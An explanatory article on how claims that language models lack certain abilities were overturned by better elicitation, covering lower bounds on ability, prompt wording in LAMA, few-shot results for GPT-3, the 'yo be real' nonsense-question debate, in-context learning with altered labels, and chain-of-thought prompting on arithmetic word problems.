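# Language model abilities once judged absent that better prompting later revealed

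## What does it take to show that a language model cannot do something?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces words likely to follow it. A negative result is a published finding that a model, or a whole kind of model, fails at a task. Some negative results have held up, but later work overturned others, in several well-known cases by changing the question and not the model. How much to trust a negative result depends on what a failed test can establish, which in turn depends on how a model produces an answer and how a tester scores it.

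### From text to a score

A model reads and writes in tokens, each of them often a piece of a word or a group of digits. For any stretch of text it computes a probability for every token that might come next; GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has some 50,000 to spread its probability over. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

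p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

The calculation uses the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In pretraining, the first and most expensive phase, an automatic procedure feeds the model ordinary text and gradually adjusts the weights so that, in similar contexts, the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, likens this to autocomplete. After that, the weights don't change unless someone trains the model again. Fine-tuning is further training of this kind, usually on examples of a task. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens or weakens behaviors according to people's judgments of them.

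A prompt is the text given to a language model. Bowman's example is the unfinished sentence "The translation of 'cat' in French is", whose natural continuation is the answer. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples of the task and a few-shot prompt contains a few, but neither changes the model's weights.

A language model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token, and a separate procedure, sampling, picks a token from it. The choice depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the procedure always picks the most probable token; at higher settings, it sometimes picks less probable ones. This setting can decide the result of a test. Suppose that at the crucial step a model gives 40% to a wrong digit and 35% to the right one. At temperature 0, the tester will see the wrong digit every time they ask the question. A commenter in the online discussion *Replicating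 the replication crisis with GPT-3?* reported that some of the GPT-3 errors then circulating were of this sort, and that drawing several answers and ranking them could have returned the right one nearly every time.

A benchmark is a collection of questions with known answers. A script puts each question into a prompt, and a rule for answer extraction finds the final answer in the model's output and compares it with the known one. In the LAMA benchmark of Petroni and colleagues, the fact that Dante was born in Florence becomes "Dante was born in ___", and in the simplest scoring the model gets the point if it ranks "Florence" above every other word. The score is the number of points divided by the number of questions. It also needs a baseline for comparison. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that, on the part of LAMA it uses, a program that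 always gives the most common answer for each type of fact scores 22.0%.

Evaluators choose the prompt's wording, the sampling temperature, the rule for extracting answers and the answer key, and a bad choice for any of these can produce a score of zero even if the model has the ability being tested.

### Why a failure weighs less than a success

Jiang and colleagues tested whether BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks, could name the maker of DirectX, a piece of Microsoft software. Given "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT ranked Intel first and Microsoft second, but given "DirectX is created by ___", it ranked Microsoft first. A tester who used only the first wording would have concluded that BERT lacked this fact.

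The probabilities make the case odder. Converted from the logarithms that Jiang and colleagues print, Microsoft had about 11% under the first wording and about 11% under the second. The right answer had hardly moved. What changed was Intel, which dropped from roughly 35% to 10%, and that was enough to turn a zero into a point. (It also makes for a rather thin success.)

A fair success shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes. A failure shows that this prompt, with this sampling setting and this scoring rule, did not bring the ability out. Elicitation is the general word for everything a tester does to get a model's best performance, and with it the asymmetry fits in one line:

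ability(model, task; E) = the maximum, over all e in E, of score(model, task, e)

Here E is a stated set of elicitation methods, and each e is one complete recipe that specifies the wording, the number of examples, the sampling setting, and any tools or extra training the tester allows. No recipe's score can exceed the maximum over E, so each score is a lower bound on the ability. Adding recipes to E can raise the maximum but cannot lower it. One successful recipe is enough to show that a model can do something, but to show that it cannot, the tester has to establish that every recipe in E fails.

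Changing the prompt can raise the lower bound on a model's ability by a fair amount, even when the model's weights stay the same. The smaller version of BERT scored 31.1% with the hand-written wordings of the LAMA benchmark. Jiang and colleagues collected other wordings from Wikipedia sentences and produced paraphrases by machine-translating wordings into German and back. Using the best single wording for each type of fact raised the score to 34.1%, and combining several wordings raised it to 39.6%. All three scores are correct lower bounds, and 39.6% is the most informative.

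The inequality holds for a model's true success rate under each recipe, but a score on a finite test is also affected by luck. If researchers try forty wordings and keep the best, some of its lead will be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues guarded against this by choosing their wordings on a set of facts that did not overlap with the test. They also report an oracle score, which counts a fact as known if any of the wordings retrieves it. Choosing the best wording for each question this way requires the correct answers, so nobody using the model could obtain this score in practice.

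### Why the set has to be stated

A tester who can give a model unlimited help can get the right output from nearly any model on nearly any task, for example by putting the answer in the prompt or fine-tuning the model on the test questions. Finding some way to get the right output is therefore not enough to show that the model has the ability.

*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts a fact as known if the model can answer under at least one phrasing. An algorithm searches for the best prompt, which may reword the question but must keep its meaning, including the subject and the relation asked about. On a test of true facts, Meta's LLaMA 2 got 23.69% with one randomly chosen phrasing, 50.00% if any of the ready-made paraphrases counted, and 69.84% with the prompts the algorithm found.

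Because the search works by raising the probability of the expected answer, it could leak that answer to the model. Yin and colleagues checked this by running the same procedure on invented facts, where a pass can only come from leakage or bias. With the searched prompts, 3.41% of the invented facts passed, against 1.32% with a single plain question, which is a tolerable amount of leakage. A different method did far worse. It shows the model a statement, asks whether it is correct, and counts the fact as known if any paraphrase gets a yes. When LLaMA 2 was tested this way, 36.46% of the invented facts passed, but only 24.73% of the true ones in the test above. Yin and colleagues attribute this to a preference for answering "true". If a fact counts as known whenever any method gets a pass, a single unreliable method can therefore produce many false positives.

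Many publications don't state which set E of elicitation methods they used. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their capability results as lower bounds, along with the conditions that produced them. Developers' disclosures can also be hard to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes one suite of tests in which E differed by subject: hacking problems counted as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded, self-improvement tasks often allowed a single attempt, and multiple-choice questions on biological risks were scored by the consensus of 32 answers.

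### Gwern's remark and Bowman's two warnings

The idea of a lower bound predates the models that made it famous. Petroni and colleagues used the phrase in September 2019 because they had written one template per type of fact and could see that other templates did better or worse. Jiang and colleagues used it two months later.

On July 17, 2020, when outsiders had just begun to try GPT-3, Gwern Branwen tweeted the version that people quote: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Branwen, an independent writer who had spent weeks experimenting with the model, added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where it had failed him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post from the same month on how prompts affect the model's fiction, likewise remarks that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work".

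Taken literally, the remark makes it impossible to prove that a model cannot do something, because a defender can always suggest another prompt. Researchers can fix this by stating which set of prompts their claim covers. If they claim that none of two hundred specific prompts got a model above chance, others can check the claim and could find it false.

Gwern's practice was less absolute than his slogan. His long page about GPT-3 lists four usual causes of error: too little room for text in the model's input, poor prompts, the way text splits into tokens, and noisy sampling. Only after excluding those does he start to consider that language models might be unable to do the task at all. He did take seriously a failure on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or an even number of ones. He looked at the model's probabilities instead of sampled answers,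 and they stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many solved examples he put in the prompt. That is better evidence of inability than a wrong answer, though only for the prompts he tried. In the DirectX case, the right word was the second most likely and a better question could elicit it, but here the probabilities didn't favor the right answer at all.

Bowman, who worked at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2023 that a model's failure in some setting is not reliable evidence that it lacks the skill or the knowledge. Once someone finds a suitable prompt, he notes, the model often does well consistently across many instances of the task, which is hard to explain as luck. His clearest case is the request to "think step by step", which turned failure into success on entire categories of math and reasoning problems. Since a model's developers may not have found such a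 prompt, Bowman concludes that no known procedure can rule out surprises of this kind before release.

His second, opposite warning is that one success is weak evidence of a general ability, especially when someone chose it for a demonstration. He points to a widely shared example in which GPT-4 wrote drawing instructions for a unicorn, and notes that a model can have memorized a specific example or trick from its training text. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes one such trick. In tests of whether sentence A implies sentence B, a model can score well by relying on words the two sentences share. Without this overlap, its performance may fall to chance.

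For a success to count as fair, the questions should be new to the model and numerous, the score should beat guessing, and nobody should choose the examples after seeing the results. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar questions, so a single failed question is not enough to diagnose a missing capability. This stable pattern is different from the model's maximum performance, and it is what a company should care about if it wants to rely on the model. The claim that a model *cannot* do a task is about maximum performance, so fair successes can refute it even if the model is unreliable.

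Negative results still have value. Bowman considers positive results on well-designed measures much more reliable than negative ones, but he also says that many sound studies had tried in good faith to elicit abilities and found that models failed, sometimes with something as simple as negation. He says these failures appeared to reflect systematic weaknesses.

### Four ways to overturn a failure

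When a later study reports success where an earlier one reported failure, it matters a lot what changed between them. The examples in this table are invented.

| What changed | Example | What it shows about the model that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt, with the same weights | A model muddles the dates in a timetable, then gets them right when the prompt names the date format. | It had the ability. |
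| The test | The answer key says 14 where the truth is 15; with the key corrected, the model passes. | It had the ability, provided that testers ran this same model again or regraded its old answers. |
| The resources | A model fails at multiplying nine-digit numbers, then passes with a calculator. | The model can do the task with that help. How much the model contributed is a separate question. |
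| The model | Last year's model fails a quiz on tax law and this year's passes it. | Nothing directly. |

A better prompt is always tried on the same model that failed, so if the model then succeeds, this proves it had the ability all along, unless the prompt contains the solution. A corrected test proves the same thing only if the answers that pass it come from the model that failed, whether they are its original answers or new ones.

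Added resources cause the most argument because they range from small to large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then built new scaffolding around the same model, which is software that gives a model tools and lets it work in several steps. The figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and to 100% with several. The 5% figure is now misleading, but the 71% measures the model together with its scaffolding, and the model alone, given one try, is no better at finding flaws than before. Training is the extreme case, because enough fine-tuning can teach a model a task from scratch, and success is then little evidence about the model that first failed.

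A finding that one named model cannot do a task still holds when a newer model succeeds. But the newer model's success refutes the broader claim, which authors often add, that language models in general cannot do the task. Bowman, citing his own earlier paper on the dangers of underclaiming, argues that even consistent failure by one model is far from enough to show that no other model can succeed.

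A study can also change both the model and the prompt, and the score alone then doesn't show which change caused any improvement. Running the old model on the new prompt can show whether the prompt made a difference.

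## What did examples in the prompt reveal in GPT-3?

Before 2020, a developer who wanted a language model to do a particular task usually fine-tuned it on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of solved examples. Prompted without fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) got 4% on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions. It scored 55 on CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, more than 35 points behind the best fine-tuned system. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) cited both scores in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and wrote that prompting needed "substantial improvement" before it would be practical. The same paper introduced GPT-3, whose prompted scores came close to those of fine-tuned models on several tasks and beat them on a few.

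One of the tasks in the paper is to recover a word after someone has inserted random symbols between its letters. With two (invented) examples, a few-shot prompt could look like this:

```
h.o/u!s e = house
g!a-r.d/e n = garden
w/i n.t!e-r =
```

GPT-3 continues the text, and after two lines of this pattern the natural continuation is "winter". It takes in at most 2,048 tokens at a time, enough for 10 to 100 examples on most tasks. A one-shot prompt contains a single example, and the zero-shot prompts in the paper usually just describe the task.

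### Scores with and without examples

Brown and colleagues tested the same GPT-3 model in all three ways, so differences within a row of this table come from the prompt. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
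| Removing inserted symbols | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 |

Each arithmetic test used 2,000 random problems and counted only exact answers. GPT-3 solved one in 25 four-digit addition problems without examples and one in four with fifty examples. That is still poor arithmetic, but a tester who had tried only the zero-shot prompt could easily have reported that GPT-3 can't add four-digit numbers.

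Memorized answers don't explain much of GPT-3's success at arithmetic. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's mistakes also looked like those of someone working out the sum, such as forgetting to carry a 1.

More examples do not always improve a model's score. A smaller version of GPT-3, with 13 billion weights instead of 175 billion, scored 15.4% on two-digit addition with no examples, 73.0% with one and 55.5% with fifty. Finding that model's best score therefore requires testing several numbers of examples, not just the largest.

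Examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's score on factual questions by 27 points on WebQuestions but only 7 on TriviaQA. A few dozen solved questions can hardly contain the answers to all the others, so most of the facts behind the 27-point gain must already have been in the weights. Brown and colleagues suggest that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training data. If so, the examples mostly showed the model what kind of answer to give.

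A similar problem is easier to see in LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, but nothing in an ordinary prompt indicates that the next word must be the last. After "he opened the door and saw his", the word "old" is a sensible guess, but it can't end the sentence. Shortly before GPT-3, other researchers had noted that doubling the size of the best models raised the LAMBADA score by only 1.5%, and argued that building ever larger models was not the way forward.

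Brown and colleagues rewrote each passage to end with a blank, followed by an arrow and the answer, and put several solved passages before the one GPT-3 had to complete. In this format, a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights beat the previous record holder, a Microsoft model with 17 billion. The two models differ in more than the prompt, but the result suggests that some of the apparent limit came from how researchers had posed the task. With only one example in the new format, GPT-3 fell below its zero-shot score, perhaps because it needed several to recognize the pattern.

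Comparisons with GPT-2 need more care, since GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many weights and far more training text. On CoQA, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no added examples and 85.0 with several. Of the 30 points it gained over GPT-2, 26.5 came with the new model and only 3.5 with the examples. These experiments don't overturn the finding that GPT-2 did badly when prompted, but they do refute the broader belief that a language model needs fine-tuning to be any good at a task.

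### Tasks on which examples didn't help

Word-in-Context is a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "they fished from the bank" and "the bank raised its fees". Given 32 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, about the same as random guessing. Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings, but none did well. BERT-Large, a far smaller model, reached 69.6% after fine-tuning, so the task was within reach of the language models of the time.

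GPT-3 was also weak on other tasks that compare two pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-3 processes text in one direction only, which may be a handicap when a task requires looking back at the first sentence in light of the second. This is a good negative result because it covers many examples and several wordings, fits a wider pattern, and has a possible cause. But it covers only one model and the phrasings that its developers thought of.

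On other tasks, the examples made almost no difference. GPT-3 answered about half of the ARC Challenge questions correctly with or without solved examples in the prompt. It could almost never spell a reversed word forwards, even after a hundred examples. This failure has more to do with how GPT-3 splits text into tokens than with prompting.

### "Yo be real"

In July 2020, Kevin Lacker gave GPT-3 an informal Turing test. It did well on simple factual questions, but it also answered absurd questions as if they made sense. Asked how many eyes the sun has, it answered one. Asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, it answered two.

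*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, a blog post written in response, describes how Nick Cammarata of OpenAI added a preamble to Lacker's prompt. The preamble described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and two nonsense questions followed as examples. With this prompt, GPT-3 rejected the absurd questions. Cammarata said he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so the blogger ran a larger test, with 13 solved questions in the prompt and the temperature at 0.

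GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The nonsense question it missed asked for the volume of a square, which people also get wrong. One of the sensible questions it rejected was "How does a computer hard drive work?" The blogger then noticed that both of the prompt's examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. With two sensible "How" questions added to the prompt, GPT-3 answered correctly, and "yo" was no longer among its ten most likely first words.

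Other errors of this kind remained. The prompt gave "Where do rocks learn to play piano?" as an example of nonsense, and GPT-3 then also rejected "Where do people learn to play piano?" In all, the blogger tried eight sensible questions modeled on the nonsense examples, and GPT-3 rejected six. The tally of 29 out of 36 does not include these questions.

The dispute started again in June 2022, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published an article in *The Economist* with new examples of absurd questions that GPT-3 had answered as if they made sense. "rictic", a user of the forum LessWrong, replied with a version of the earlier remedy, reporting that GPT-3 could often tell absurd questions from sensible ones if the prompt gave it the option of answering "yo be real".

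Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. He also thought the prompt was flawed, because in real conversation "yo be real" is a fair reply to a meaningful question that nobody could be expected to answer. His own prompt therefore gave an example of each of three allowed responses: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question GPT-3 couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for pure nonsense.

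As Davis had predicted, GPT-3 dismissed some odd but meaningful questions, such as whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. It responded with "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the Iliad. Of the seven questions it answered, it got five right. Davis published all of the questions he had tried with this prompt, about 25 in total, and concluded that GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance but was certainly not reliable.

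Both sides were partly right, but neither had shown as much as their slogans suggest. Lacker's questions show that GPT-3 doesn't object to nonsense unless prompted to, since another answer is the likely continuation of a text in which every question gets an answer. Cammarata's prompt got GPT-3 to object without any change to its weights, which disproves the stronger claim that GPT-3 computes nothing that distinguishes an absurd question from a normal one.

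Davis was right that the distinction it draws is not quite the one between sense and nonsense, and the piano questions support him. But unusualness can't be the whole story either. The blogger also asked six questions about physically strange things, including whether a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox, and GPT-3 didn't call any of them nonsense. (It thought the bulldozer would fit.)

Davis reports in his notes that he also tried some of the same questions with rictic's original prompt, which doesn't offer "I don't know" as a reply. Where GPT-3 had said "I don't know" before, it now gave wrong answers. This partly excuses those earlier replies, which were embarrassing on such easy questions but accurate.

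Davis had been in a similar argument two years earlier. In August 2020, he and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, published a list of GPT-3's failures in *MIT Technology Review*. In one prompt, a lawyer finds his suit pants stained on the morning of a court date and remembers that he owns a clean, stylish bathing suit. GPT-3 continued the story by having him wear it to court. In another, the narrator has left clothes at the dry cleaner's and asks where they are. GPT-3 replied, "I have a lot of clothes."

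Critics objected online that these prompts read like the openings of comic stories and didn't call for a sensible answer. This seems fair for the lawyer prompt, since a writer who mentions a bathing suit is probably going to use it. It's less convincing for the dry cleaner prompt, which ends with a plain question. Defenders of the list replied that a system that really understood the situation wouldn't depend so heavily on the wording, and that people in real life don't phrase their questions as test items. That is a good argument about how far to trust GPT-3, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 lacked the knowledge. Showing that would have required testing it on the same situations worded in several other ways.

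### Do examples teach the task or identify it?

The jump from 4.0% to 25.5% could mean that GPT-3 learned something about addition from the fifty solved sums, or that it could already add to some extent and the sums showed that addition was the task. Brown and colleagues leave the question open and suspect that the answer varies by task. GPT-3 must have learned French in training, because a page of translated sentences is far too little to learn a language from. It more likely learned to unscramble words from the examples in the prompt, since the unscrambling tasks are artificial and GPT-3 could rarely do them without examples.

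In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argue that examples often serve for "task location", or picking out one of the many tasks the model has already learned. They tested French-to-English translation on two of the smaller GPT-3 models, using BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. The larger of the two scored 18.7 with a copy of OpenAI's zero-shot prompt and 27.9 with ten examples in OpenAI's style. It scored 33.3 with no examples when the prompt was just "French:" and the sentence, followed by "English:".

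Adding one example to the bare format lowered the score to 27.6. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and found that GPT-3 treated the example as part of a continuing story, so content from the example appeared in the translation. With ten examples, the score returned to 33.4, no better than with none.

The result is narrower than the thesis, though. On the smaller model, OpenAI's ten examples did slightly better than the bare format without any (25.1 against 23.5). OpenAI had also reported 38.3 with 64 examples, probably on the larger model, which beats all of the new prompts. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't fit 64 examples into the version they had access to. They do show convincingly that OpenAI's zero-shot score of 22.4 underestimated the model, since the bare format scored about 11 points higher on the larger model without any examples.

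A more direct test is to corrupt the examples. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 examples of tasks such as judging whether a text is hateful, and replaced the correct labels with labels drawn at random. The model's answer is then

ŷ = the label y in C that maximizes P(y | x₁, ỹ₁, …, x₁₆, ỹ₁₆, x)

where C is the set of allowed labels, x₁ to x₁₆ are the example texts, ỹ₁ to ỹ₁₆ are the random labels and x is the new text. If the model were learning the task from the pairs, random labels should ruin it. They cost between 0 and 5 points in nearly all cases, across six models from 774 million weights up to GPT-3 and 26 sets of questions (six of them for GPT-3). For the most part, models with randomly labeled examples still did much better than models with none.

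Min and colleagues then changed or removed other parts of the examples to see what the models had been using. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences mostly lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Listing only texts or only labels removed most or all of the benefit of the examples. On these tasks, the examples mainly showed the model what kind of text to expect, the possible answers and the layout. A tester with no labeled data can therefore attach random labels to some unlabeled texts and get nearly the few-shot score, so a plain zero-shot score underestimates what the model can do even for such a tester.

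Min and colleagues note that they tested only tasks with a fixed choice of answers, which leaves out arithmetic. They also note exceptions to the average results. With one model, random labels lowered the score on a set of financial news sentences by nearly 14 points. In a reply, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that systematically reversing the labels substantially reduces performance in classification.

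Reversed labels are a harder test than random ones. Random labels carry no information, so a model can ignore them and rely on what it already knows with very little loss in accuracy. Reversed labels consistently follow a different rule, which a model that learns from its examples should adopt. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test on several families of models in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that had learned the reversed rule would get well below 50% right.

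When the labels in the examples were reversed, GPT-3's accuracy fell only to roughly chance at every size, so the examples disrupted its answers without making it adopt the new rule. The accuracy of a later OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all of them reversed, so it was following the examples most of the time. Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", so that a model could succeed only by working out from the examples what each word stood for. Small models lost a lot of accuracy, while the largest lost little.

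The claim that models don't learn from their examples was itself a negative result, and it held much better for GPT-3 on classification than for the stronger models that followed. Even for GPT-3, it can't be true of every task. Examples raised its accuracy on symbol removal from 8.3% to 67.2%, and it had probably never seen that task in training. Addition looks more like a case of identifying the task, because GPT-3 got 76.9% of two-digit sums right with no examples, and fifty answers without working are little help in learning to carry.

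People who use today's chat models seldom write out solved examples, because a plain request is normally enough. Developers achieved this by changing the models' weights through instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as requests so that it can identify a task from a description alone. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. On the tests with meaningless labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points and nearly matched a PaLM almost eight times its size. When every label in the examples was reversed, PaLM's accuracy, scored against the original labels, fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM fell below chance. Instruction tuning had made the models better at learning an arbitrary rule from examples, but less likely to follow one that contradicted the labels' ordinary meanings.

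## Why did asking for steps help with arithmetic word problems?

GPT-3 got only 25.5% of four-digit addition problems right, even with fifty solved examples in the prompt. Word problems are harder because the solver first has to work out which calculations to do. By the end of 2021, two large studies had given reasons to think language models would stay bad at word problems for a long time.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) introduced DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, and compared it with much smaller models trained on the same text. Gopher improved on the best smaller model by more than 25% on 79 of 152 tasks and showed no gain on only 16. But mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense benefited least from size, and Gopher did worse than the smaller models on tests of abstract algebra and high-school mathematics. The paper concludes that for some kinds of mathematical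 and logical reasoning, it is "unlikely that scale alone will lead to performance breakthroughs".

The other study put a number on the problem. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, presented GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that take between two and eight steps and need nothing beyond early algebra. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the training part of the set and plotted the scores against size. If the trend continued, a model would need 10¹⁶ weights to solve 80% of the test problems, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. The largest GPT-3 scored about 33% after this training, so the extrapolation amounts to roughly ten points for every tenfold increase in size:

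score(N) ≈ 33 + 10 × log₁₀(N / 175 billion)

Cobbe and colleagues called the extrapolation naive. They used it to argue for a different method, in which a second model, the verifier, picks the best of 100 candidate solutions. This method raised the largest GPT-3's score to about 55%.

*TinyGSM* later reported 80.1% on GSM8K for a model with 1.3 billion weights, nearly eight million times smaller than the one in the extrapolation. Kellogg (2025), in a short post on Bluesky, compared the same extrapolation with a reported 89% for Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion weights. Strictly speaking, neither result contradicts Cobbe and colleagues, who assumed that a model would learn from GSM8K's own training problems. The TinyGSM model learned from problems and solutions that GPT-3.5-turbo had generated, and this better training data let it reach a score that would have taken far too long to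 reach by making models larger.

The models behind this forecast were already writing out their steps, so step-by-step prompting alone doesn't explain why the forecast was wrong. They had been fine-tuned on GSM8K's training solutions, which show each step, and they imitated them. When Cobbe and colleagues instead trained a model with 6 billion weights to give only the final answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. This was good evidence, by October 2021, that steps help a model trained to write them. Nobody had yet shown, on problems like these, how much a model without that training would gain if it were only prompted to write steps.

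### Worked steps in the examples

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jason Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed the usual few-shot prompt only by adding reasoning steps before each example's answer. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The usual prompt gives just the answer, 11. The new prompt also includes the steps: Roger started with 5 balls, two cans of three make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11.

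The next question is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the example that gave only the answer, the model answered 27. After the example that also showed the steps, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. The steps a model writes before its final answer are called a chain of thought.

Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, solved 17.9% of GSM8K problems when prompted with ordinary examples and 56.9% when prompted with eight worked examples. The higher score beat the fine-tuned GPT-3 with its verifier, although nobody had trained PaLM on these problems. More ordinary examples could not make up the difference, since going from 8 to 16 brought no significant gain in preliminary tests. Wei and colleagues concluded that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

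The researchers also tested whether the result depended on who wrote the examples. Three of them wrote solutions independently, and they took others from GSM8K, whose solutions were written by hired workers. All of these beat the ordinary prompt on arithmetic by a wide margin. On other tasks, the writer mattered more. In one, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had either flipped it or left it alone. It scored 99.6% with one person's examples and 71.4% with another's, compared with 50.0% with ordinary examples.

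In the paper's preliminary experiments, the researchers wanted a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them tried their best and couldn't write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Without the third researcher, the paper might have listed reversal among the things that language models cannot do.

### Five words and a second prompt

A model given worked examples might just copy a method from the prompt. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples and added only the sentence "Let's think step by step". Their method prompts the model twice, first to get the reasoning and then to get an answer that a script can score.

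In one test problem, Megan gets 11 pieces of Halloween candy from neighbors and 5 from her older sister, and eats 8 a day. How long will the candy last?

1. The first prompt contains the problem, followed by the start of an answer: "Let's think step by step."
2. The model continues the text at temperature 0. It writes that Megan has 16 pieces in total and that, at 8 pieces a day, they make up two days' worth.
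3. The second prompt consists of everything so far, including the model's own reasoning, plus the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is".
4. The model writes 2, and the script takes the first number it finds.

In symbols, x is the problem, t the step sentence and a the answer phrase, and a comma joins pieces of text:

z = model(x, t)

ŷ = model(x, t, z, a)

Here z is the reasoning and ŷ is the final answer. The ordinary zero-shot method computes model(x, a) directly, with nearly the same answer phrase, so the two methods differ only in the five words and the reasoning that follows them. Without that reasoning, the model's answer was that Megan's candy would last three days, and it gave the same answer after eight ordinary examples.

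Kojima and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned descendant of GPT-3, on GSM8K and on MultiArith, a set of 600 easier but still multi-step problems. They also collected results for PaLM. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and a dash means they list no score.

| Prompt | text-davinci-002, MultiArith | text-davinci-002, GSM8K | PaLM, MultiArith | PaLM, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
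| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 | 25.5 | 12.5 |
| Eight ordinary examples | 33.8 | 15.6 | – | 17.9 |
| Step sentence, no examples | 78.7 | 40.7 | 66.1 | 43.0 |
| Eight worked examples | 93.0 | 48.7 | – | 56.9 |
| Step sentence, vote over 40 solutions | – | – | 89.0 | 70.1 |
| Eight worked examples, vote over 40 solutions | – | – | – | 74.4 |

Adding "Let's think step by step" improved text-davinci-002's accuracy far more than eight ordinary examples did. Two ordinary examples worked as well as eight, so a ninth would hardly have helped. Worked examples improved accuracy even more. In the last two rows, PaLM writes forty solutions to each problem at a higher temperature, and the most common final answer is used. PaLM's weights are the same in every row, but the voting rows need about forty times as much computation.

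OpenAI didn't publish text-davinci-002's training data, which could have included many worked solutions. The original GPT-3 of 2020 is a cleaner test because it had no instruction tuning. On MultiArith, it scored 3.3% with the question only and 8.1% with eight ordinary examples. It scored 19.0% with the step sentence and 44.3% with eight worked examples. An ordinary few-shot test in GPT-3's first year would therefore have missed much of what the same weights could do with a better prompt.

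Asking for steps did not help smaller models. GPT-3 versions with 0.3, 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights scored around 2% on MultiArith with or without the request. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, responded to one problem by writing "Step 1: Step 2: Step 3:" and so on past Step 25, with nothing between the labels. Wei and colleagues likewise found that worked examples lowered the scores of most models with fewer than 10 billion weights, because the models wrote fluent solutions that made no sense.

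On GSM8K, PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights scored 2.1%, 7.0% and 12.5% with the question only, and 2.4%, 10.5% and 43.0% with the step sentence added. The question-only scores show the disappointing trend that *Scaling Language Models* described for Gopher, and its claim about scale *alone* largely holds. But the largest models were much better at reasoning than the small ones. A prompt that demanded an immediate answer hid most of the difference, which made it natural to infer that they were hardly better.

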